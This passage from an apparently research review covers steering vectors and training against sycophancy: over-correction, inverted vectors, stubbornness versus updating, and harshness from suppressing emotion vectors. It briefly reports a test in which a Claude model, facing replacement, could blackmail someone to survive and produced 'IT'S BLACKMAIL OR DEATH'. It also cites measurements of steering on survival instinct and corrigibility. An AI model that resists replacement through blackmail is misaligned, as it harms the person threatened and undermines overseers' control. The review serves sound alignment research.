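| Autonomy | At 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10 | Breakdown: no tool calls above 5 |
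| Tool-use eagerness | At 2, scenarios without a tool call rose from 38% to 58%; at 3, tool calls rose from 1.34 to 4.26 per scenario | Different behaviour: 88% of calls were web searches |
| Deference, added only while the model read the prompt | Little effect at 1; fewer questions and more independent action at 2 | Near-breakdown: no tool calls in 84% of scenarios at 3 |
| Persistence and risk calibration | Questions to the user became rarer, with no other activity in their place | Inactivity |

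The autonomy vector comes closest to producing a coherent opposite. A model that mostly asked for help became one that mostly acted without asking, and it stayed that way at coefficients of 2 and 3 before collapsing at higher ones. Steering can therefore produce an opposite disposition within a limited range of coefficients.

For tool-use eagerness, by contrast, a coefficient of 2 made the model less active than before, and a coefficient of 3 made it far more active. A developer who stopped at 2 would have concluded that the vector reduced tool use. The type of activity also changed, from mainly asking questions in the unsteered model to mainly searching the web at 3.

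The deference result is also odd. Yap measures deference by whether the model asks the user anything, and adding the deference vector made the model ask less. This may be because the vector's training examples treated deference partly as following instructions literally and not challenging them, and a model that follows a task literally may carry it out without asking questions.

Yap measured incoherence as the share of scenarios without a tool call, so a model that replied sensibly in plain text would also count as incoherent. The size of the vector does not fully explain the collapse. At a coefficient of 3, the tool-use vector was larger relative to the activations than the deference vector. Yet the model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios under the tool-use vector, compared with none when the deference vector was applied at every token.

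### Traits that hardly move

For some traits, a higher coefficient changes little. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at steering coefficients from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points at the highest coefficient. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Most of the rest were "intractable", meaning that their scores started and stayed low, or that the model refused to write the examples needed to compute a steering vector.

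All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and goal-orientation, were natural in both models. They gained an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy increased the most, and the models showed none of these strongly by default.

The scale explains part of the pattern, because a trait that starts at 85 can gain at most 15 points, however far the activations move. Training may also have fixed the default traits in place, which would reassure anyone worried about overshoot. But Zeng and colleagues only added the vectors. They did not test whether subtracting them could drive down a default such as empathy, which is more relevant to over-correction. Impoliteness was steerable in both models, so a model that is polite by default can still be pushed into rudeness.

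The researchers also added two vectors at once in Qwen3-8B, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. For some pairs of steerable traits, both scores ended more than 20 points below what each vector achieved alone. This never happened when one of the two traits was a default. The researchers measured only how strongly each trait appeared, so the low scores could come from incoherent text or from coherent text that showed neither trait. Similarly, when a developer steers against several traits at once, a coefficient that is safe for one vector may not be safe in combination with another.

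### Reaching the opposite, and harming good answers

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested the opposite direction explicitly. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model questions with two answers, one showing a target behaviour and the other its opposite. The seven behaviours included refusal, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans). They steered with vectors built from mean differences and chose the coefficient for each behaviour on a separate set of questions.

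With negative coefficients, the model chose the target answer for only 10% to 28% of the questions, depending on the behaviour. A model that could no longer tell the answers apart would choose it about half the time, so breakdown alone would not explain this systematic shift to the opposite answer.

It is less clear that this amounts to an opposite disposition. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate the target behaviour from 1 to 10 in open-ended answers generated with coefficients of +1 and −1. The ratings at the two coefficients differed by 0.40 points for refusal, 2.28 for corrigibility, and no more than 2.66 for any behaviour. The multiple-choice tests allowed coefficients up to three times as large, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. Still, a model can change its choice between two given answers without writing very differently when it composes its own.

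Im and Li's most important result for over-correction concerns questions that the model already handled well. They selected the questions on which the unsteered model preferred the target answer, then steered it further towards the target. The average probability of the target answer fell for all seven behaviours:

| Behaviour | Change with the mean-difference vector | Change with the classifier vector |
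|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | −53.3 points | +7.4 points |
| Corrigibility | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| Refusal | −33.5 | +2.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | −24.0 | +9.8 |
| Self-awareness | −20.8 | +1.4 |
| Coordination with other AIs | −9.1 | +8.8 |
| Choosing one box in Newcomb's problem | −6.6 | +12.4 |

The mean-difference vector still gave the best results of the methods compared when averaged over all questions, because its improvement of the bad answers outweighed its damage to the good ones. Similarly, Buchan found that steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with true statements. In both studies, the harm was confined to cases that needed no correction.

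The cause may be the size of the step. A mean-difference vector measures how far a typical bad example has to move to reach the good ones. A good example is already there, so the same shift moves it away. The second column supports this explanation. Im and Li also trained a classifier to separate good from bad examples and used its weights as a vector. In the corrigibility examples they plotted, this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. It helped the good answers for all seven behaviours.

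The harm still does not come simply from moving too far along the vector. If position on the vector determined behaviour, a model that moved further towards corrigibility would choose the corrigible answer with more confidence, not less. The good answers seem to have moved into a region where the vector no longer has its usual effect. The test offers only two answers, so it cannot show whether the model in that region had the opposite disposition or was merely confused.

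### Vectors that work backwards

A model can also show the opposite trait because the vector had the opposite effect from the start. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, 2026) looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They computed a mean-difference vector for each attention head, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another.

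The researchers kept vectors that were good at detecting a concept, as measured by the probability that a text showing the concept lies further along the vector than a text that does not. A useless vector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the Qwen model, one vector for wealth-seeking scored 0.97, but adding more of it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often, and subtracting more of it made the model choose them more often.

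They found inverted vectors in all three models for all five concepts they tried, which also included truthfulness and refusal. They discarded coefficients that damaged the output, for example by causing invalid answers or making the model choose the same letter more than 80% of the time. At the far end of these curves, the model is therefore still usable but shows less of the concept. But they searched for the three strongest cases for each combination of model and concept, so the results show that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are.

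Torop and colleagues traced the inversion to later heads. Adding an ordinary vector moved these heads' activations towards the concept, as if the text contained more of it, while adding an inverted vector moved them away, as if the concept were absent. This shift occurred before the model generated any tokens, so the researchers could use it to predict a vector's effect. On 90 vectors, half of them inverted, the predictions were right 82% of the time.

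Inference-time intervention, an established method, steers many attention heads at once and gives them all the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads with a predicted inversion improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Some earlier steering failures may therefore have occurred because the steered heads had opposing effects.

Testing a range of coefficients can help distinguish over-correction from an inverted vector. As the coefficient rises, an over-corrected model approaches neutral and then passes it, while a model steered with an inverted vector moves the wrong way even at small coefficients. The two look the same if a developer tests only one strong setting. Over-correction calls for a smaller coefficient, and an inverted vector calls for the opposite sign.

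### What carries over from finished models to training

Steering during training and steering during use have some problems in common. A low trait score can come from a broken model, so it needs a coherence score beside it. The right coefficient varies between models and traits, and researchers have not found a simple property of the vector that predicts it. Both methods can also do harm that does not appear in the average score for the target trait, such as the lost capitals in Grant and colleagues' experiment and the spoiled good answers in Im and Li's.

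The dose at which steering breaks a finished model does not carry over to steering during fine-tuning. A finished model cannot adapt to the vector, so every answer receives the full shift. During fine-tuning, the weights adjust until the model can produce the training answers despite the vector, and those answers are coherent text. The vector is also removed before anyone uses the model. This may be why coherence held across coefficients from 0.5 to 9 in Grant and colleagues' sweep but fell from the beginning in Bas and Novak's. The coefficients are on different scales, but the curves also differ in shape.

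A vector's strength in a finished model also doesn't reliably predict its strength in training. When Grant and colleagues added a vector for pirate speech to a finished Qwen3-4B at a coefficient of 3, the model scored 0.1 for pirate speech. Adding the same vector during training on pirate answers lowered the score after training from 95.2 to 2.5. The reverse happened with making things up, which was among the easiest traits to amplify in the finished models tested by Bas and Novak and by Zeng and colleagues. Preventative steering barely reduced it in either Qwen model trained on invented facts. This comparison is weaker than the one for pirate speech because the studies used different models.

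In one case, the vectors' effects on the finished model matched their effects during training. Qwen3-4B refused to write malicious examples, so Grant and colleagues' first malice vector for it captured the difference between refusals and normal answers. This vector made the finished model produce incoherent text and did not protect the model during training. A second vector, computed from another model's malicious answers, worked in both settings. Testing a vector on the finished model can therefore expose a badly built one, though in the pirate example a vector failed this test and still worked in training.

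The harm to good answers may carry over to preventative steering, which also adds the same vector to text that needs no correction. If the weights learn to offset the vector on that text, the offset will remain after training. The medical experiment was well suited to testing this because its ordinary and self-written answers needed no correction, but measuring the harm would have required scores for the opposite traits.

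Inverted vectors, which suppress a trait when added to a finished model, could do more damage when added during training. If one also suppressed the trait during fine-tuning, the weights would have to learn more of the trait to fit the data, and the model would end up worse than with no defence. This is a prediction, because Torop and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The malice vector in Grant and colleagues' main experiments did not behave this way, since it lowered the malice score at every coefficient.

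Mistakes are also harder to undo when steering is applied during training. If a developer steers a finished model and sees it become contrarian, they can lower the coefficient before the next answer. After preventative steering, the change is in the weights, and trying another coefficient means another training run. For Grant and colleagues' small models and dataset, a run took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, so testing several coefficients was quick. A large commercial model would need far more computing power, and a developer might have to choose a coefficient with much less evidence about which one would leave the model neutral.

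## Does training against sycophancy make models stubborn or contrarian?

Training against sycophancy can make a model stubborn. In several experiments, models that learned to resist empty objections also became less willing to accept good evidence. There is almost no evidence on whether such training can make a model contrarian, so that it drops a correct answer because the user agrees with it. The experiments used corrective examples, system prompts and changes to finished models, but none used preventative steering.

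### Measuring yielding and updating separately

Ma and colleagues have a model answer each question twice, first on its own and then after a further message. They calculate two rates from the changes:

yielding rate = (correct answers abandoned after an unsupported objection) / (all correct first answers)

updating rate = (wrong answers corrected after evidence) / (all wrong first answers)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it abandons 30 of those 60 answers when the user objects, its yielding rate is 50%. If it corrects 24 of the other 40 after reading a relevant passage, its updating rate is 60%.

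The objection gives a wrong answer but no reason for it: "I think the answer is [wrong answer]. Are you sure?" The evidence is a short factual passage that supports the right answer. It appears either as a reference note or as the user's own view, which begins with "I think".

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). Before any training, the Llama and Gemma models yielded 50% to 74% of the time on average, while Qwen3 yielded only 17% of the time. Also before training, the models gave less weight to evidence when it came from the user. Average updating rates were 54% to 64% when a passage was presented as a reference note. When the same passage was presented as the user's own view, the rates were 7 percentage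 points lower on average for Llama-3.1 and 15 points lower for Gemma, with the other two models in between.

### Preference training lowered both rates in most cases

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer stood firm after an unsupported objection. Llama-3.1-8B had only 336 such pairs. Its rates on held-out questions changed as follows, in percentage points:

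| Dataset | Yielding | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training reduced the model's updating from reference notes more than its yielding to empty objections. Before training, on a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the model had yielded 91% of the time and updated 80% of the time. If the held-out questions were similar, the trained model still yielded to more than half of the empty objections but updated from only about a quarter of the notes. It had become more stubborn and worse at telling evidence from pressure.

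On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both of Llama's behaviours. Training only on examples of warranted updating also lowered yielding by 26.4 points, so the two goals can support each other. The dataset alone doesn't explain this success, because Gemma's results on PopQA were mixed. Its yielding fell by almost as much as Llama's, but its updating also fell, by 3.4 points with reference notes and 15.7 points with the user's evidence.

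Preference training lowered yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 at least one updating rate also fell. The nine include very small losses, such as the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA in the table, which corresponds to only about two questions. For Qwen3, preference training raised yielding on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

The trade-off also appears without preference training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers alone, yielding fell in 13 combinations, and updating also fell in 9 of those. Llama-3.1-8B's loss on EX-FEVER was much smaller, at about 10 points, but Llama-3.2-3B's updating from reference notes fell by 30.4 points. Steering the finished models produced similar trade-offs.

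Over-correction also happens in the other direction. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on examples of warranted updating, it corrected more of its errors on AQuA after reading a reference note (up 15.0 points) but also yielded more (up 11.7 points). One-sided training seems to work partly by raising or lowering a model's general willingness to change answers.

### Training on both kinds of example

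Training on both sets of examples together reduced the problem, and all three rates improved in 9 of the 16 combinations. Llama-3.1-8B's yielding on EX-FEVER fell by 26.4 points, while its updating rose by 0.9 points with reference notes and 9.7 points with the user's evidence. Joint training therefore kept most of the benefit without the large loss in updating, which suggests that the loss came from training only on examples of standing firm.

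Joint training worked less well in other cases. Llama-3.2-3B still updated from reference notes 24.3 points less on EX-FEVER, and Llama-3.1-8B gave in 11.1 points more on AQuA.

The evidence in these tests always supports the right answer, so a model could score well by accepting anything presented as a reference note. Only tests that also include misleading or irrelevant notes could show that joint training teaches a model to weigh evidence.

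### Fine-tuned models that reject correct hints

The supervised fine-tuning in these experiments follows the approach in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Each training example in that paper contains a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A made-up professor agrees or disagrees with the claim, but the target answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The researchers removed claims that the model classified incorrectly when no opinion was present, reasoning that it couldn't learn from them that truth is independent of opinion.

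These data do not teach a model to oppose users, because the target answer agrees with users who are right. But the filtering leaves only questions that the model already answers correctly, so no example includes a user who is right when the model is wrong. A model could fit all the examples by ignoring users completely, which would make it stubborn.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested for this kind of over-correction. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and added a hesitant but correct hint: "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure". They then measured how often each model accepted the hint after different treatments:

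- **Step-by-step prompting** asks the model to reason before it answers, with no further training.
- **Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning** uses data like those of Wei and colleagues.
- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning, which here rewards correct final answers.
- **SMART**, the researchers' own method, searches through many possible lines of reasoning and also rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer.

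The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the question contained a user's error.

| Treatment | Correct hints accepted, Llama 2 | Correct hints accepted, Mistral | Correct hints accepted, Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5's accuracy despite a user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
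| GRPO | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

The fine-tuned models accepted the fewest correct hints, but the researchers don't report how often the original models accepted them, so the table can't show how much of the rejection came from fine-tuning. The original models probably accepted most correct hints, because they accepted most wrong ones. When a user gave a wrong hint, the original Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 11.5%.

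Rejecting these hints is not always a mistake, either. The user gives no reason and admits to being unsure, so the hint is "valid" mainly in hindsight. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, and by that standard a model with good grounds for its own answer could reasonably keep it. Low acceptance is stronger evidence of stubbornness in Ma and colleagues' experiments, where the user supplies relevant facts.

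The last column suggests that anti-sycophancy fine-tuning made the model firmer but left it partly deferential. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 rejected more than half of the correct hints, yet it still lost much of its accuracy when the user made an error. SMART did much better on both tests, so a model can resist users' errors without rejecting most of their correct suggestions.

### Deference to users and to reliable sources

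To explain the trade-off, Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy about facts as a failure in the useful process of revising answers in light of new information. On this view, a sycophantic model gives the user's assertion too much weight, so an intervention that makes the model give less weight to all new information will also reduce sycophancy.

Researchers gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. When a question included a false claim, the models followed the claim more often if it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than if it came from the user. The more accurate the source was said to be, the more often they followed it. If the user and a professor each backed a different wrong answer, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the professor's.

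Seeking approval seems to matter less. In one experiment, the researchers told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the answers by a similar amount in both cases. But models still followed unsupported claims from users more often than claims from unnamed third parties.

Half of the test paired questions that the models had answered wrongly with correct suggestions, so that useful changes could be compared with harmful ones. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. A test that measured only deference to users would make Opus 5 look far better, but it would not show how rarely Opus 5 accepted well-supported suggestions, including correct ones.

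This comparison does not show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 stubborn. The models differ in many ways, and a model that is more confident in its first answer will resist everyone more. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, with and without a measure against sycophancy. They used system prompts that warned only about the user and, in two open models, inference-time steering. When models adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, they also adopted fewer from trustworthy sources such as experts and textbooks. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

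### Shared components inside the model

The two behaviours also depend partly on the same components. Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that support deference to users in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave way to a user's wrong suggestion or unexplained doubt. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest to zero, in models with billions of weights.

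On new questions with similar user messages, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the rate unchanged. Scores on general tests mostly stayed close to the original, so the drop does not appear to come from broad damage to the model.

The researchers chose the weights without using any examples of reliable sources, but removing those weights weakened the influence of reliable sources too. The table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the claimed answer, measured in log-odds. Zero means no movement, and a negative number would mean the model moved away from that answer.

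| Situation | Llama, original | Llama, weights removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, user claims a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Model wrong, user claims the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Model wrong, reliable source claims the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53%, while that of a user's wrong claim fell by 35%. In Qwen, the influence of the correct claim fell by 25% and that of the wrong claim by 42%, so the unwanted drop was smaller than the intended one.

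When the researchers chose weights again using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When they repeated the selection for sycophancy with different examples, the overlap was 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore share some weights, but a more selective method might still separate them.

Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap with a different method. For each neuron and attention head, they estimated how much the second message changed its activation and how much that change affected the model's choice between the right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50.

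The average shift in activations caused by an objection pointed in a broadly similar direction to the average shift caused by evidence, with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset. Removing the part the two shifts had in common before steering made the steering slightly more selective.

These similarities could overstate what yielding and updating have in common. Each shift is the difference between a conversation with a second message and one without, and any second message might produce part of that difference. A neutral message, such as a thank-you, would have been a useful control. The experiment that removed weights is stronger evidence because it tested how changing the model affected both behaviours.

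If the two share a direction, preventative steering could also cause stubbornness. In the toy model, a coefficient of 2 left the finished model 1.25 units from its starting point, in the direction opposite the trait. If the sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for updating, the same change would move the model 0.75 units away from updating. This is only a prediction, because the directions Ma and colleagues measured are not the trait vectors used in preventative steering. The preventative steering experiments described so far did not measure updating.

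### When deference hides an existing reluctance to update

A model may also have been too slow to revise its beliefs before any training against sycophancy, and its deference to users can partly hide this problem. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing a model's stated beliefs with the beliefs that its own estimates imply.

They ask the model how likely an outcome *X* is, and how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to *X* after learning *E*:

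*P*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* | *X*) *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* | not *X*) (1 − *P*(*X*))]

Suppose a model gives *X* a probability of 50%, and gives *E* a probability of 80% if *X* is true and 20% if *X* is false. Learning *E* should raise the probability of *X* to 80%. If the model gives 65%, it has under-updated by 15 points. The user then says they believe *X*, and the model moves to 75%. Its error shrinks to 5 points, although it moved only to match the user. If the model had instead given 90% after learning *E*, the same 10-point increase would have made its error larger.

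Atwell and colleagues ran this comparison on predictions about how conversations would end and on judgements of what is moral or culturally acceptable. When models had under-updated and then moved towards the user's view, the average error fell for every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.09 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for Mistral 7B. Moving towards the user increased the error when a model had over-updated.

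This result is partly arithmetic, because raising a probability that is too low reduces the error unless the increase goes far past the target. The target also depends on the model's own estimates, which may be wrong. Atwell and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as one error masking another, not as a benefit of sycophancy.

Even so, the result makes a lower updating rate after training harder to interpret. The training may have taught the model to ignore good information, or it may have removed deference that had been offsetting an existing reluctance to update. Users find the model stubborn in both cases, but the existing reluctance would remain even if the developer used a gentler measure against sycophancy.

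### A test that separates stubborn from contrarian

A stubborn model keeps its answer whatever the user says, while a contrarian model moves away from whatever the user supports. The two often behave alike, so a test can clearly distinguish them only if it includes a user who endorses a correct answer.

| Situation | Neutral model | Stubborn model | Contrarian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, user proposes a wrong answer without evidence | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
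| Model wrong, a reference note supports the right answer | Corrects itself | Keeps its wrong answer | Corrects itself |
| Model wrong, user gives evidence for the right answer | Corrects itself | Keeps its wrong answer | Rejects the user's answer |
| Model right, user endorses its answer | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Drops its answer |

Ma and colleagues presented evidence in two forms, as a reference note and as the user's view, which cover the middle rows of the table. After preference training, Llama-3.1-8B's updating on EX-FEVER fell by about 50 points with both forms. This fits general stubbornness, because a contrarian model would still have accepted the reference notes.

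On AQuA, the same model's updating fell by 18.3 points when the evidence came from reference notes and by 53.2 points when it came from the user, so part of the drop was specific to the user. The model may have learned to discount messages that begin with "I think", since both the user's evidence and the unsupported objections begin that way. But discounting what the user says is different from opposing it, and only the last row of the table can distinguish the two.

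Ma and colleagues did not test that situation. Beigi and colleagues gave their correct hints only to models that had answered wrongly. They also write that earlier fine-tuning methods make models reject correct statements from users, citing Wei and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues tested their models on false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and a model that disagreed with everything would have had a perfect score. They say they left out correct sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise them even when no user gave an opinion.

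No published study appears to have measured how often training against sycophancy makes a model abandon a correct answer that the user endorses. Claims that such training makes models contrarian therefore lack direct evidence.

Two results suggest that reducing sycophancy need not make a model contrarian. When Shapira and colleagues removed weights, both models still moved towards the user's claim in every situation they measured, but less far. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give consistent probabilities whether or not the user stated a view. Before training, the user's opinion moved the model by 1.16 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to about 76%. Afterwards, the shift was 0.78 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 with preference training. A contrarian model would have had a negative shift. These are averages, so a model could still oppose users in some cases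 while following them in most. Neither method trained the model on examples of disagreement, which seem more likely to teach opposition.

The closest evidence for contrarian behaviour comes from inference-time steering, which made Buchan's Llama model agree less often with true statements. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) extends this kind of test to self-correction and finds that the strength of the effect depends on how much the model may write before answering. With room to reason, a model can respond even to an unexplained challenge by checking its work and correcting a mistake. Training a model to dismiss every such challenge could remove this benefit. The two rates that Ma and colleagues use would not reveal the loss, because Ma and colleagues raise unsupported objections only to correct answers.

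Researchers already have suitable designs for the missing test. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses three versions of greatest common divisor problems, in which the user gives no answer, a correct answer or a wrong one. A contrarian model would do worse when the user gives a correct answer than when the user gives none. But the study's training examples make a model more sycophantic, so its results do not show what happens after training against sycophancy.

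*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) comes closer, using preference training against sycophancy on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Each trivia question appears twice, once with a user who is wrong and once with a user who is right. The preferred answer corrects the first user and agrees with the second, so that the models don't learn to "always disagree". Held-out questions balanced in the same way would allow a direct test for contrarian behaviour.

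Balanced examples of this kind protect less well against stubbornness than against contrarianism. A model that disagreed with everyone would fail half of them, but a model that already knew the answers could get them all right while ignoring the user. To learn when to change its mind, a model also needs examples in which it starts out wrong and the user gives it a good reason to reconsider.

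## Does steering against flattery make models cold or harsh?

Steering against flattery can make a model harsh, but this varies between models. When researchers suppressed positive emotions in models that had already been trained, one became harsher as it became less sycophantic, a second did so only under strong steering, and a third did not become harsh. Fine-tuning on answers without warmth has made models at least plain, but the main study of such training did not measure harshness. None of these experiments used preventative steering.

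A flattering answer usually combines a friendly tone with a judgement more favourable than the facts support. A measure against flattery can change either. Suppose a user who has been feeling low plans to put their savings into a café that opens for one hour a day. The answers below are invented.

| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flattering | "What a wonderful idea! You'll do brilliantly." |
| Warm | "I'm sorry things have been hard. I'd hold off on the café, though, because one hour of sales a day won't cover the rent." |
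| Plain | "I'd hold off. One hour of sales a day won't cover the rent." |
| Harsh | "Anyone who can add up would see that one hour of sales a day won't cover the rent." |

The last three answers make the same correct judgement, so a test of accuracy or sycophancy would give them the same score. Telling them apart requires a separate score for tone. The harsh answer is an over-correction. The plain answer would suit most users, but it may seem cold to someone who has just said they feel low. A loss of warmth can therefore be an improvement or an over-correction, depending on the conversation.

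### Subtracting positive emotions

The clearest report of harshness concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activations typical of each emotion. They used the resulting vectors, one per emotion, to steer the model during inference. The vectors represent emotions, not sycophancy itself.

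Vectors for positive emotions such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but also harsher, according to *The geometry of yes*, a follow-up study on the research forum LessWrong.

Subtracting a "loving" vector removes affection directly, so the harshness may come from the missing affection rather than the drop in sycophancy. The result therefore doesn't show that less flattery always means more harshness. Subtracting an emotion can also take a model well past neutral. In a separate test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. When Anthropic subtracted the "calm" vector, the model produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

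*The geometry of yes* repeats the sycophancy experiment on two open models, Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud" into one positive-emotion vector. They then gave the models 100 prompts containing things like delusional beliefs, bad business ideas or pseudoscience. A judge model labelled each answer as sycophantic or not, and separately as warm, neutral or harsh. Merely polite answers counted as neutral, and cold or condescending ones as harsh.

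Before steering, about 20% of Qwen's answers and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Adding the positive-emotion vector made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting a large amount of it from Qwen almost eliminated sycophancy but made more of its answers harsh. Gemma gave no harsh answers at any setting.

The models may differ partly because the researchers steered Gemma less. They used coefficients down to −0.5 for Qwen but only −0.2 for Gemma, which became unstable beyond that. Qwen became harsh at strongly negative coefficients, so Gemma may not have been steered strongly enough to do the same. But if Gemma breaks down before it turns harsh, this vector may be unable to make it harsh while keeping it coherent.

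### Separating warmth from the wish to please

The researchers suspected that positive emotions increase sycophancy because they overlap with a tendency to seek approval. To test this, they built a second vector from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Its cosine with positive emotion was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, so the two vectors had a lot in common. They then removed the shared part. If *p* is the positive-emotion vector and *a* the approval-seeking vector, both scaled to length 1, the remainder is:

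*r* = *a* − (*a* · *p*) *p*

For example, if *p* = (1, 0) and *a* = (0.74, 0.67), the remainder is (0, 0.67), which has no component along *p*. The researchers rescaled the remainder to length 1 before steering with it.

The full approval-seeking vector raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. Without the part it shares with positive emotion, the vector lowered sycophancy, and the answers stayed warm. The positive emotion vector still raised sycophancy without its approval-seeking part. So the part of approval-seeking that increased sycophancy seems to be the part it shares with happiness, love and pride.

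*The geometry of yes* presents the remainder as a possible way to reduce sycophancy without making a model harsher. In Qwen, however, sycophancy fell only from about 20% before steering to about 18%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts. The experiment gives better evidence that the remainder no longer increases sycophancy than that it reduces it.

These results suggest a risk for preventative steering. Flattering answers tend to be warm, so a sycophancy vector computed from them probably contains some warmth. An overshoot along that vector could leave the finished model colder than the original. Removing the warm part of the vector first might prevent this, but it might also make the vector much less effective against sycophancy. Both predictions need testing, because the experiments with emotion vectors involved no fine-tuning.

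### Steering towards a critical role

Another way to reduce agreement is to steer a model towards a role that involves criticism. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested ready-made vectors for three such roles: Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as an ordinary assistant. With the vectors added, fully trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B answered philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion.

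For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. On average, the role vectors reduced the models' preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the targeted vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Qwen figure is less impressive than it looks because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy there. The role vectors beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

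A vector could reduce agreement by making the model dispute everything. The philosophical questions can't rule this out, because they have no agreed right answers, but the Gemma results provide some evidence against it. The Skeptic vector lowered the rate at which Gemma chose the user's answer by 9.6 points, from about 60% to roughly half. If users' opinions were evenly split between the two options, a model that ignored those opinions would match them about half the time, while a contrarian model would match them less often. However, each question appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the same letter would also match users half the time, and Gemma had a strong bias towards option A.

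The researchers therefore also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, the model stated the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. An AI grader left three of the Devil's Advocate answers unresolved.

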